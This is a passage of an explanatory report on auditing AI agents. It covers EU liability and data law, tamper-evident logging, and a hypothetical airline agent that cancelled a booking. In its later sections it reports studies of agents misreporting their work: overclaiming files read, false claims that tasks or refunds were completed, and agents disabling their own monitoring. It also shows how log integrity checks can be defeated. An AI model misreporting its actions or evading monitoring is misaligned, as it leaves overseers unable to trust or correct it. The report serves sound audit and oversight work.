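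Some systems may be exempt from these duties even after the new dates. Under the European Parliament and Council's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. Public authorities must still make the systems they use comply by August 2030. Agents may benefit less from the exemption than other products, because companies often replace the underlying language model, which looks like a significant design change.

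A power introduced in 2026 lets the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explanations relating to them, and to retain the data it needs to assess compliance. The power applies whether or not a system is labelled high-risk. It covers systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined. The Office can act on a complaint, but the explanation goes to the Office, not to the person who complained.

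### Evidence for a claim for damages

Someone who sues over an injury has to prove particular facts, and an explanation helps only if it bears on those facts. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger set out what they usually are. A claim against the producer requires proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The claimant might need to show that a sensor failed, or that the producer hadn't trained the system for the setting in which it operated. A claim against the user usually requires proof that the user was at fault, for instance by failing to step in. The court then needs to know when the user could reasonably rely on the system, what information they had, and whether they could override it.

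Courts therefore need more than an account of the accident. Buiten and colleagues also identify "second-order explanations", which are evidence of the information that the system or its maker gave users before and during operation, and that the maker gave certifiers. It is much harder to blame a driver if the car never gave a warning to take over. Courts may also want failure rates for the whole fleet, which a single trace cannot provide.

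In other cases, courts may need less detail than engineers expect. A claimant who alleges discrimination has to show that the outcome violated their rights, not that the training data were biased. Buiten and colleagues also think that a court can sometimes assign liability without knowing exactly what happened inside the system, by asking whether the producer tested it adequately and marketed it responsibly. They don't want producers to escape liability by pleading that "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know". A producer that can't explain a particular action should at least have to explain what it did to limit unpredictable behaviour. They suggest that a product might count as defective if the producer could reasonably have chosen a more explainable design.

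The EU has since finished revising its liability rules. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it in national law. It treats software as a product and addresses the claimant's main difficulty, which is that the manufacturer holds most of the evidence.

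Suppose a delivery robot sold in 2027 knocks down a cyclist, who sues the manufacturer. The cyclist must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a medical report and a witness statement. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which might include the robot's logs and test results. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

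If the manufacturer fails to disclose what it should, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The cyclist still has to prove the injury and that the defect caused it, although the court will presume causation if the injury is of a kind typical of that defect. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but it bears the burden of proof.

The directive limits any advantage a manufacturer might gain from keeping no records, even though it can only disclose what it has. First, a court must presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the directive's preamble mentions products that lack the logging the law requires. This rule will have little effect on most AI systems until the AI Act's logging duty begins. Second, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant who shows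 that a defect is likely can benefit from a presumption.

The directive does not help with claims against users. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims involving AI. Buiten and colleagues mention this proposal as a pending reform, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The existing directive also covers only certain losses, chiefly death, injury, damage to private property and destruction of private data, and does not cover purely financial losses.

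### Vehicles

The AI Act leaves road vehicles largely to vehicle law, where recording duties are older and more specific. UN Regulation 157 sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the driver stays ready to take over. Cars with these systems must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records when the lane-keeping system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. It also records detected collisions and serious failures. Each entry includes the date, the time to the second and, where appropriate, the reason for the event, such as the driver braking.

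The recorder's main use is to establish whether the person or the system was driving. It can show that the system was active when the car hit something, or that the system had prompted the driver to take over nine seconds before the collision. The regulation does not require this device to record what the car detected or how the car classified it. In Winikoff's example, the car misclassified a pedestrian whose packages hid the person's shape. The required entries would show the collision but not the misclassification.

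To find such causes, investigators need the power to demand more than the minimum record. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors modelled on those who investigate air and rail accidents. Their purpose is to identify and reduce risks from self-driving vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. They can require people to give information and can enter premises to look for evidence. The Act also makes it a crime for the companies responsible for these vehicles to withhold safety information in certain circumstances, or to give false information. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so these powers are mostly not yet in use.

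Investigating causes separately from assigning blame probably produces franker explanations, as it has in aviation. But an injured person still needs someone to establish liability, which an inspector's report won't do.

### The booking case under these rules

The GDPR is the passenger's best hope, if the airline is based in the EU or offers flights to people there. The agent cancelled the booking with no human involvement, using the passenger's message and booking record. The official guidelines that the Court of Justice cited in its ruling list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. The airline might reply that the agent made no decision and merely carried out a request, but the passenger had only asked about the options.

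The airline would then owe the passenger a short account of how the agent actually used their data. The airline might explain that the agent took the message to mean neither traveller would fly, and that the agent would have kept one seat if the passenger had written "I still want to go". The airline should test the second claim before making it. The companion, whose seat the agent also cancelled, can ask for an explanation too, even though they never contacted the airline.

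The GDPR forbids solely automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. If the news of the companion's illness led to the cancellation, the airline may have to admit in its explanation that the decision was unlawful.

However, the GDPR normally allows a month for a reply, and by then the seat may be gone. The right to have a human review the decision is more useful to the passenger than the explanation, if the airline acts on it quickly.

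The other rules give the passenger little help. Selling airline seats isn't among the uses in Annex III, so Articles 12, 14, 73 and 86 of the AI Act would not apply even after December 2027. The AI Office could demand explanations from the agent's supplier if that company also developed the language model, but the office has no duty to pass them on. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the loss of a seat. The passenger may well have a claim for breach of contract, but that claim depends on whether the airline was entitled to cancel, and the airline could settle it without explaining anything.

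Small changes to the facts would remove even the GDPR right. If a clerk had properly reviewed the agent's proposal and approved it, the decision would no longer be solely automated. If the agent had overpaid a fuel supplier by $340, the loss would fall on the airline, and only its contract with the agent's supplier could entitle it to an explanation. If the cancellation tool had failed that night, the agent would have made the same mistake, but both seats would have stayed booked and nobody outside the airline would have been entitled to an explanation.

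## Keeping records that a later explanation can rest on

Whatever the passenger is entitled to ask, the airline can answer only from records made that night. Rerunning the agent later is a poor substitute because both the booking and the agent may have changed. The supplier may have replaced the language model with a newer version, and an engineer may have edited the agent's instructions because of the complaint.

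*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a robot design in which one central component receives all the sensor data and makes the main decisions. This component also stores the data, the beliefs it formed from them, and the event that triggered each plan. Other components may exchange data directly only if the central component gets the same data at the same time. The design had not yet been implemented, but the paper describes how it would work in a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the system can report that it detected an obstacle on the way to B and show the image.

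An agent built on a language model has no ready-made list of beliefs and plans to store. It runs inside a harness, the software that passes messages to the model, carries out the model's tool calls, and usually writes the log. In the booking case, a useful log would contain the following.

| What to record | In the booking case | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The passenger's message, and the booking as the tool returned it | The booking has since changed |
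| Actions, with arguments and results | Which seats the agent cancelled, the $340, each tool's reply | "Cancellation tool called" doesn't say which seats |
| Options considered | Any text in which the model weighed writing back to the passenger | A model asked the next day may make up a list |
| Retries | A first attempt to cancel one seat, which the tool rejected | It would show that the agent tried to keep the other seat |
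| Approvals | Who approved the refund, when, and for how much | The payment looks the same either way |
| Hand-offs | What the agent told a separate refund agent, if there was one | Instructions can get lost between agents |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and refund policy in force | Later tests need the same set-up |

Logs of long runs also need to show how the conversation was summarized. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which can omit an instruction such as "confirm before cancelling". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which identifiers and fixed constraints remain after each summary, along with a pointer to the full transcript. Without this record, an investigator who finds the instruction at the top of the log might conclude that the agent ignored it, when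 it was no longer in the model's context.

### Five conditions for an auditable run

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives what the record must contain from the verdict an auditor has to reach. The verdict covers an action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part depends on its own condition, and if any condition fails, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

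Action recoverability is how much of what happened can be recovered from the log. The first measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the second is the average share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. Suppose each of the agent's five steps that night needs four fields: the tool, its arguments, the result and the time. A log that lists all five steps but gives only the tool and the time scores 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. An auditor reading it would know that the agent cancelled something but not what it cancelled.

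Lifecycle coverage is the extent to which a log shows the phases surrounding an action, such as retries, approvals, fallbacks and hand-offs. In one example, an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version and a person has approved the rewording. If the log holds only the final email, the auditor can't tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy. Coverage is measured by both the share of phases that the log shows and the total length of the missing ones, because one missing phase out of ten might be a single step or a thousand. Neither measure distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, which Nian and colleagues leave as an open problem.

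Policy checkability concerns whether an auditor can tell from the log if the agent complied with its policies. The main measure is the share of policies that can be checked this way, and a second is the delay between a violation and the moment it can be detected from the log. The condition covers only rules that a program could check, such as "this tool needs prior approval", and not rules such as "treat passengers considerately".

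To attribute responsibility, the auditor traces an action from the component that carried it out back to the person or organisation that initiated it. The measures are the share of actions with a complete chain and the average number of links recovered. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. Without linked records from all three agents, the user doesn't know whom to ask for a refund. A complete chain only shows who passed the task to whom, so the auditor would still have to compare what each agent received with what it passed on to find where the request for a low fare was dropped.

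The last condition, evidence integrity, is whether anyone could have altered the log. Nian and colleagues grade it from 0 to 3 (no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed) and also measure how long checking takes. The other four conditions depend on it, because a detailed log is little use if someone may have edited it.

A run counts as auditable when its scores meet thresholds chosen for that deployment, but Nian and colleagues don't say how to choose them. An airline might accept gaps in its record of lookups, but one refund in a hundred missing from the record is probably too many.

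### How one missing field can make a policy undecidable

Checking a policy against a log can show that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if the log's records of the relevant steps lack even one field needed to decide it, however many events the log contains.

Suppose the airline requires a person's prior approval for refunds above $200. To check the $340 refund, an auditor needs the amount, the time of payment, and the time and scope of any approval. The log records the amount and time of every refund but has no field for approvals. The auditor can see that the rule applied, but can't tell whether a manager approved this refund by phone, approved a whole class of refunds in advance, or nobody approved it at all. All three cases would produce the same log, and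 more entries of the same kind would not help the auditor distinguish them.

The proposition is only about the log, so other evidence may still settle the case. For instance, the airline could ask the manager, although what the manager remembers after a complaint is weaker evidence than a log entry made before the payment.

An empty approval field is much more informative than a missing one, provided the system reliably fills the field when someone approves an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one email, the approval server's log is complete and holds no matching approval, so the agent broke the rule. For another, the firm lost the log for the hour when it was sent while moving the server's storage, so no one can tell whether the agent complied. Zhao treats the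 lost log as a separate failing, but not as proof of a violation.

How much the field proves also depends on which system writes it. For the email that broke the rule, the agent's own chat interface had logged a user's confirmation, which shows only that the interface recorded a click under the user's account. Zhao's firm requires an approval that comes from a separate server and names the recipient and the exact attachment. The airline's equivalent would name the booking and the amount, so that nobody could use an approval for $34 to cover $340, though no log shows what the approver understood.

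### Append-only, hash-chained and signed logs

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. This protection depends on the software that enforces it, and an administrator with direct access to the storage may be able to bypass it.

A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. The log works as follows:

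1. It begins with a fixed starting value.
2. For the first entry, the software joins the starting value to the entry's text, computes the fingerprint of the two together, and stores it with the entry.
3. For each later entry, it joins the previous fingerprint to the new text and does the same. In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the entry, H the hash function, and ‖ means "joined to".
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every fingerprint from the start and looks for the first mismatch.

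*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working log of this kind. If somebody changes $340 to $140 in the fourth entry, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches. If they also recompute that fingerprint, the fifth entry fails the check, and so on to the end of the log. But someone who can rewrite the entire log can recompute every fingerprint, and the altered log will pass. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore lets operators deposit the latest fingerprint in an outside store that nobody can overwrite.

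In a signed log, each entry or batch of entries carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check where the entry came from and that it hasn't changed since it was signed. Signing an old log doesn't show whether it was changed before it was signed.

### Why an intact log can still be wrong

All three protections apply to entries that already exist. A log can pass every check and still have missing or false entries.

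Crashes can erase log entries. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of a system that allows an agent to refund $450 just before its database crashes and loses the last few seconds of entries. The remaining chain of entries still passes verification. Shaw tested a system that avoids this loss by saving each decision to disk before releasing it. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the client was in the log. When Shaw changed the set-up so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, crashes in five runs erased the records of seven decisions, and every chain still passed verification.

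At low load, writing the log entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On a laptop, one customer organisation could sustain a median of about 58 decisions per second, which is plenty for an airline's overnight messages. But the log lists decisions, and some of the resulting actions may never have happened. In the fault tests, 287 requests got no answer but still left an entry, and 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second limit.

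The harness can also leave things out of the log or record something false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, half the time by omitting the model's reply and half the time by inventing a sentence. The harness's hash chain still verified every time. They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls without any tampering in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. The harness rejects a reply that contains several calls, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

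Careful reading doesn't reliably catch altered logs. The model with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of clean ones, and a panel of people did worse. Checking against a second log worked much better. This log was kept outside the harness and recorded everything that passed between harness and model, every process started and every file changed. A program, with all its rules fixed beforehand, checked each log against the other. It caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest.

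Zhao gives a general argument for the second writer. Suppose only the agent and the team running it write the records. A month in which every refund had approval would then produce the same records as an otherwise identical month with one unapproved refund that they left out, so no sound method can confirm from those records that every refund had approval. The airline already has a second record, because its payment provider keeps its own list of refunds. Matching that list against the agent's log every night would expose both unlogged refunds and logged refunds that never went out.

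### How practical such records are

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements, all made with tools they developed themselves.

Nian and colleagues' program Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy, and produces signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so delay is a poor reason for not keeping such records. However, the steps they list as part of the delay don't include waiting for an entry to reach the disk, which was a large part of the overhead in Shaw's system.

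Nian and colleagues also report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which found 617 security problems, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The scan provides little direct evidence about logs. Nian and colleagues argue that projects lacking basic security are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, which is plausible, but they didn't score the six projects on the five conditions. The count also warrants some caution, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of an AI assistant, a later version of the scanner classed 90% of its raw findings as likely false positives.

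The remaining experiments test what can still be recovered when the logs are gone. A method called implicit execution tracing slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that only the holder of a key can detect. Given a text written by four to six agents, an auditor with the key could attribute 82 to 87% of the tokens (words or word fragments) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, accuracy fell to between 21 and 25%, though other methods reached at most about 4%.

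The pattern has to be in place before the text is written, so this is also a form of record-keeping. It would help the airline identify which of several agents wrote the confirmation email. It couldn't show whether anyone approved the refund, because a field that left no trace anywhere can't be recovered. None of these studies audited a deployed system from start to finish. Nian and colleagues looked only at open-source projects, and companies' private systems may keep better or worse records.

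### Storage, privacy and secrets

Storage is the easiest requirement to estimate. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 512 bytes per log entry. At that size, a run with a thousand entries takes up about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day take up about half a terabyte. This assumes that each entry holds only a fingerprint of the content and a pointer to it, so the messages and documents themselves need additional space. A second log also adds to the total. In the Hearsay tests, it had to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but as actually stored it was 2.78 times their size.

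Privacy is harder, because the details that make a log useful are often the sensitive ones. The passenger's message mentions a companion's illness, and the airline needs that detail to explain the cancellation. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing such content in shared records with a fingerprint, and encrypting anything that must stay in so that only a chosen auditor can read it. Some information leaks anyway, because each entry reveals that an interaction took place at that time. Fingerprints also protect short, predictable values poorly, because anyone can, for example, compute the fingerprint of every amount up to $1,000 and see which one matches.

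Personal data can be deleted without breaking a chain in which every entry depends on the one before. aiAuthZ does this by storing the content in encrypted form outside the part that the chain covers. After the retention period, the system wipes the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the deletion. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place and its outcome, but nobody can read the message any more. The airline would also lose the evidence for its explanation, so it should settle open complaints before the content is wiped.

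Agents can pass passwords, access keys and card numbers to tools as arguments, which makes a log that keeps every argument a good target for thieves. It is best to remove secrets before writing the entry, because removing one from a hash-chained field later breaks the chain. Nian and colleagues mention redaction and selective recording among the possible remedies, but say they haven't established which remedies leave enough detail for an audit.

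Selective recording also reduces the volume of records. When Dai and colleagues gave model readers the second log as well as the harness's own, the readers' success at naming the fault changed by two percentage points or less in the main runs, and one reader's success fell by six points in another set of runs. But the second log had been very effective when a program compared it with the harness's log. The airline should probably put the few fields its policies depend on, such as amounts and approvals, in a fixed format that a program can check, and keep full transcripts elsewhere for the rare case that needs them.

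### What current products and standards record

Most agent software keeps some record of its runs, ranging from a chat transcript to a database of events. But Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that an outsider could not check any of their records without trusting the software that wrote them. Three of the frameworks wrote their own append-only logs, and the other thirteen had no append-only log.

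Add-on products for controlling agents often prioritise keeping the agent running over logging. Shaw's survey includes one system that writes its audit entry only after releasing the decision. Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against an organisation's rules, holds its decision log in memory and drops the oldest entries when space runs out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) protects the events it records but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. By default, even the system that Shaw tested lets an agent's action go ahead when it can't record the decision, although it notes the gap. Customers have to choose the strict setting to block such actions.

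The AI Act's logging duty leaves most of the details to standards that are still in draft. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval. A working-group draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, lists a minimum set of log fields: the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the authorisation decision and the time. Zhao points out that these fields don't include the arguments that determine an action's effect. An airline that logged only this minimum would know that its agent had requested a refund but not that it was for $340, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the $200 rule applied. OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, does ask for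 such arguments in the log.

Other proposals to the IETF come from individuals. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four linked kinds of record, covering conversations with users, actions, delegations between agents, and changes in permissions. The permission records would let an auditor reconstruct what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. Kühlewind also asked the IETF for a session to form a working group, arguing in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that existing logs don't connect what a user wanted with the permissions and actions that followed. The IETF declined the request in July 2026.

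## Checking an agent's report against what it did

Once the airline has a record of the night, it can check the agent's report against it, starting with whether the reported actions happened. In its email, the agent told the passenger that it had cancelled the booking and refunded $340. The airline needs to confirm that the agent paid the refund before asking why.

The airline can compare the email with the agent's trace and the payment provider's records. The trace shows whether the agent called the payment tool and what the tool returned, and the provider's records show whether the money moved. These can differ, for example if the provider accepted the refund at night and rejected it in the morning. The agent would then have reported its work accurately, though the passenger would still have no money. In an overclaim, by contrast, the agent reports work that its trace shows it did not do.

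### How OverclaimBench tests for overclaims

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The files contain planted defects that a careful review should find.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
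| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service keeps full card numbers and returns them on request |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch function checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
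| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Nothing prevented the agents from finishing, since the tools worked and each task's files fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and included a request to say how they had scoped their review.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line software, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs.

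To decide which files an agent looked at, a program first finds the lines that appear in only one file. It counts a file as looked at if the agent receives at least one of that file's unique lines in a tool's output. Seeing the file's name isn't enough. Lines that the agent's subagents receive count too.

Runs in which the agent touched every file need no label. For the others, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) read the agent's brief, its final message, and the list of touched and untouched files, then chose one of three labels. An admission discloses that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". An omission doesn't mention the gap but makes no explicitly false claim. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments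 service, but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. An overclaim explicitly says that the agent read files it never touched. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

### What the runs showed

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). Of these, 409 ended in an overclaim, 213 in an omission and 152 in an admission. Smyth and colleagues classify overclaims and omissions as misleading, so 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

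Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. This comparison pools tasks of very different difficulty, so it is only a rough guide to any one task. The false claim itself probably didn't cause the misses, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the rest still needed review.

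In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. The researchers conclude that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. Readers still benefited, because the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

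### Why the test can ignore intent, and where it falls short

To call an overclaim a lie, one would have to show that the agent believed it hadn't read the files and meant the reader to think it had. OverclaimBench avoids this question by comparing the report with the trace. If the agent says it read a file and nothing from that file ever reached it, the report is false, whether the agent lost track, guessed or was trying to look thorough. The quality of the brief doesn't matter either. (Whether an agent has given a false motive for something it really did is much harder to test.)

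The result doesn't show how to prevent overclaims. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, because a grader may prefer a confident summary to one that admits a gap, but they didn't test this.

The benchmark counts a run as complete if the agent touched every file, even if it read only part of them, so it probably undercounts false claims. In one run that counted as complete, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs when only 57% of their lines had reached it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

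A program establishes which files the agent touched, and a model interprets only the wording of the report, which limits the effect of using a model as judge. The model judged each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times and gave 91.1% of them the same label every time, though it could still have repeated the same mistakes. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an overclaim, so the combined figure of 80.4% varies less between runs than the separate figures do.

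A more serious limit is that all five tasks are long file reviews. Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly against Claude Opus. We can't infer much from the results about how often an agent would misreport five steps on one booking. They are more relevant to the shift manager, who might ask an agent to review all of last night's messages and be told that it read every one.

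### Misreporting in ordinary use

People who use agents for real work encounter the same problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass removed those that the log didn't support, leaving 16,118. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by saying that something was finished or working when it wasn't.

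That percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions, so it doesn't mean that agents misreport their work in more than a fifth of sessions. The study counts only false reports that a developer noticed and complained about. A developer who believed a false report, or fixed the problem without complaining, would leave no sign of it in the log.

Tang and colleagues found that the rate of such episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving misreporting rose. This may mean that agents' code improved faster than their reports did. However, the rise is no longer statistically significant when code-editor and command-line sessions are analysed separately. Part of it could be due to command-line sessions becoming more common, since misreporting makes up a larger share of the episodes in those sessions.

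*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on users' complaints. From 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, it identifies 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented what it did. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

People post about what annoys or surprises them, so the 10.3% isn't an estimate of how often this happens. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, and the failures these users had encountered most often were not the ones mentioned most often on Reddit. The users rated misrepresented actions as serious and hard to notice. They usually responded to misrepresentation by checking the agent's work by hand, which takes up some of the time that delegating the task was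 supposed to save.

An agent may also deny something it did. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports such a denial by an agent running on OpenAI's models.

### Tracing a claim to its evidence with LEDGER

Checking by hand is slow because a trace lists events in the order they happened, while a reviewer usually starts from a claim and wants to know what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that rearranges the record for this purpose. It works as follows:

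1. While the agent works, a separate program copies the session's transcript. The agent's software also notifies the program at set moments, such as before and after each tool call, but these notifications can miss some tools, so the transcript remains the main source.
2. The program sorts the transcript into Trace Records, which hold messages, tool calls, results and so on. Each record links back to its place in the transcript. Entries the program doesn't recognise get a record too, so that gaps stay visible.
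3. A language model groups the records into Evidence Nodes. One node might hold the call to the payment tool together with the tool's reply. Files, tables and other objects that the agent used or made get nodes of their own.
4. The model groups the Evidence Nodes into Workflow Nodes, which represent phases of the task such as planning, inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.
5. The model adds labelled links between nodes. A link can say, for example, that an action used or produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim.
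6. The reviewer picks a claim, follows the links back to the actions, files and checks behind it, and opens the original records.

The transcript and the Trace Records are recorded fact, but the grouping and the links are a model's interpretation, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the payment tool had replied "request received" and the agent had then emailed the passenger that the refund was complete, the model might well link the reply to the email and label the link "supports". A reviewer who looked only at the graph would accept the agent's claim without seeing that the tool had confirmed only that it received the request. The interface also logs how the model built the graph, which helps the reviewer tell an agent's error from a tracing error.

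The transcript itself can be incomplete. If the harness leaves out a tool call, as Dai and colleagues saw happen, LEDGER can't link a claim to that call.

Working backwards from claims is also a poor way to find omissions. Every statement in GPT-5.6-terra's account of its release check was true, so a reviewer who traced each one would have found evidence for it. To find the 85 modules the agent hadn't opened, the reviewer would have to start from the request and check whether the recorded work covered it. The Workflow Nodes help somewhat with this, because they show at a glance which phases took place.

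Kim and colleagues built their prototype for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and demonstrated it on two sessions, one an analysis of air-quality data and the other a coding task. These examples show how the method works, but two are too few to show how often it would catch a false claim.

### Catching false reports automatically

An airline that handles thousands of messages can't review each one this way, so it would want an automatic check to pick out suspicious reports. *AgentLTL* (2026) includes the simplest kind, a program that lists every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer and passes the answer if each one appeared in the output of some tool during the run.

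This check would catch an invented refund reference in the agent's email. It would miss an invented $340 refund if the booking record had already shown a $340 fare, because the program checks only that the number appeared somewhere, not whether the agent described it correctly.

Another common approach is to have a language model read the trace and judge whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on simulated customer-service conversations, where a program checks whether the database ends in the correct state. Agents failed in 393 of 1,797 airline conversations, and in 45% of those failures the closing message claimed success. In one, the agent announced a $686 refund that the database had no record of.

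Advani's measure covers more than overclaiming. It counts any failed task that ends with a claim of completion, so it would presumably include a case where an agent cancelled both seats by mistake and then accurately reported cancelling them.

Advani used five models as judges, each with several prompts, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

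A much simpler program, trained to recognise word patterns in labelled examples, reached about 0.83. If staff had time to review a tenth of all conversations, this program would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Because the program only recognises wording, an airline that can check its agent's reports against the payment provider's list should do that first.

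Judges can do much better when they have a written procedure to check against. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and planted a single fault in each of 300 otherwise correct runs. In 200 of these runs, the fault didn't change the agent's reply to the customer. For example, the agent might skip the eligibility check but still pay the right amount. A judge given only the request and the reply could not detect these faults, and flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the same runs without the fault. The same model, given the whole trace and told to check each step, flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

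However, this second judge caught only 18% of the faults in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. It checked the steps against the procedure but did not properly check the reply against the steps. The airline would need to ask for both checks, and should not expect results this good on real traces. Mohammadi made each fault by changing one step of a scripted run, and such faults are probably easier to spot than the failures in Advani's conversations.

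### Detecting and correcting false reports from inside the model

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch a false completion report before it reaches the user. The system reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. At each step, it combines the activations from the start of the task, the last few steps and the current step. A simple statistical classifier, called a probe, uses these to estimate the risk that the agent will falsely claim to have completed the task.

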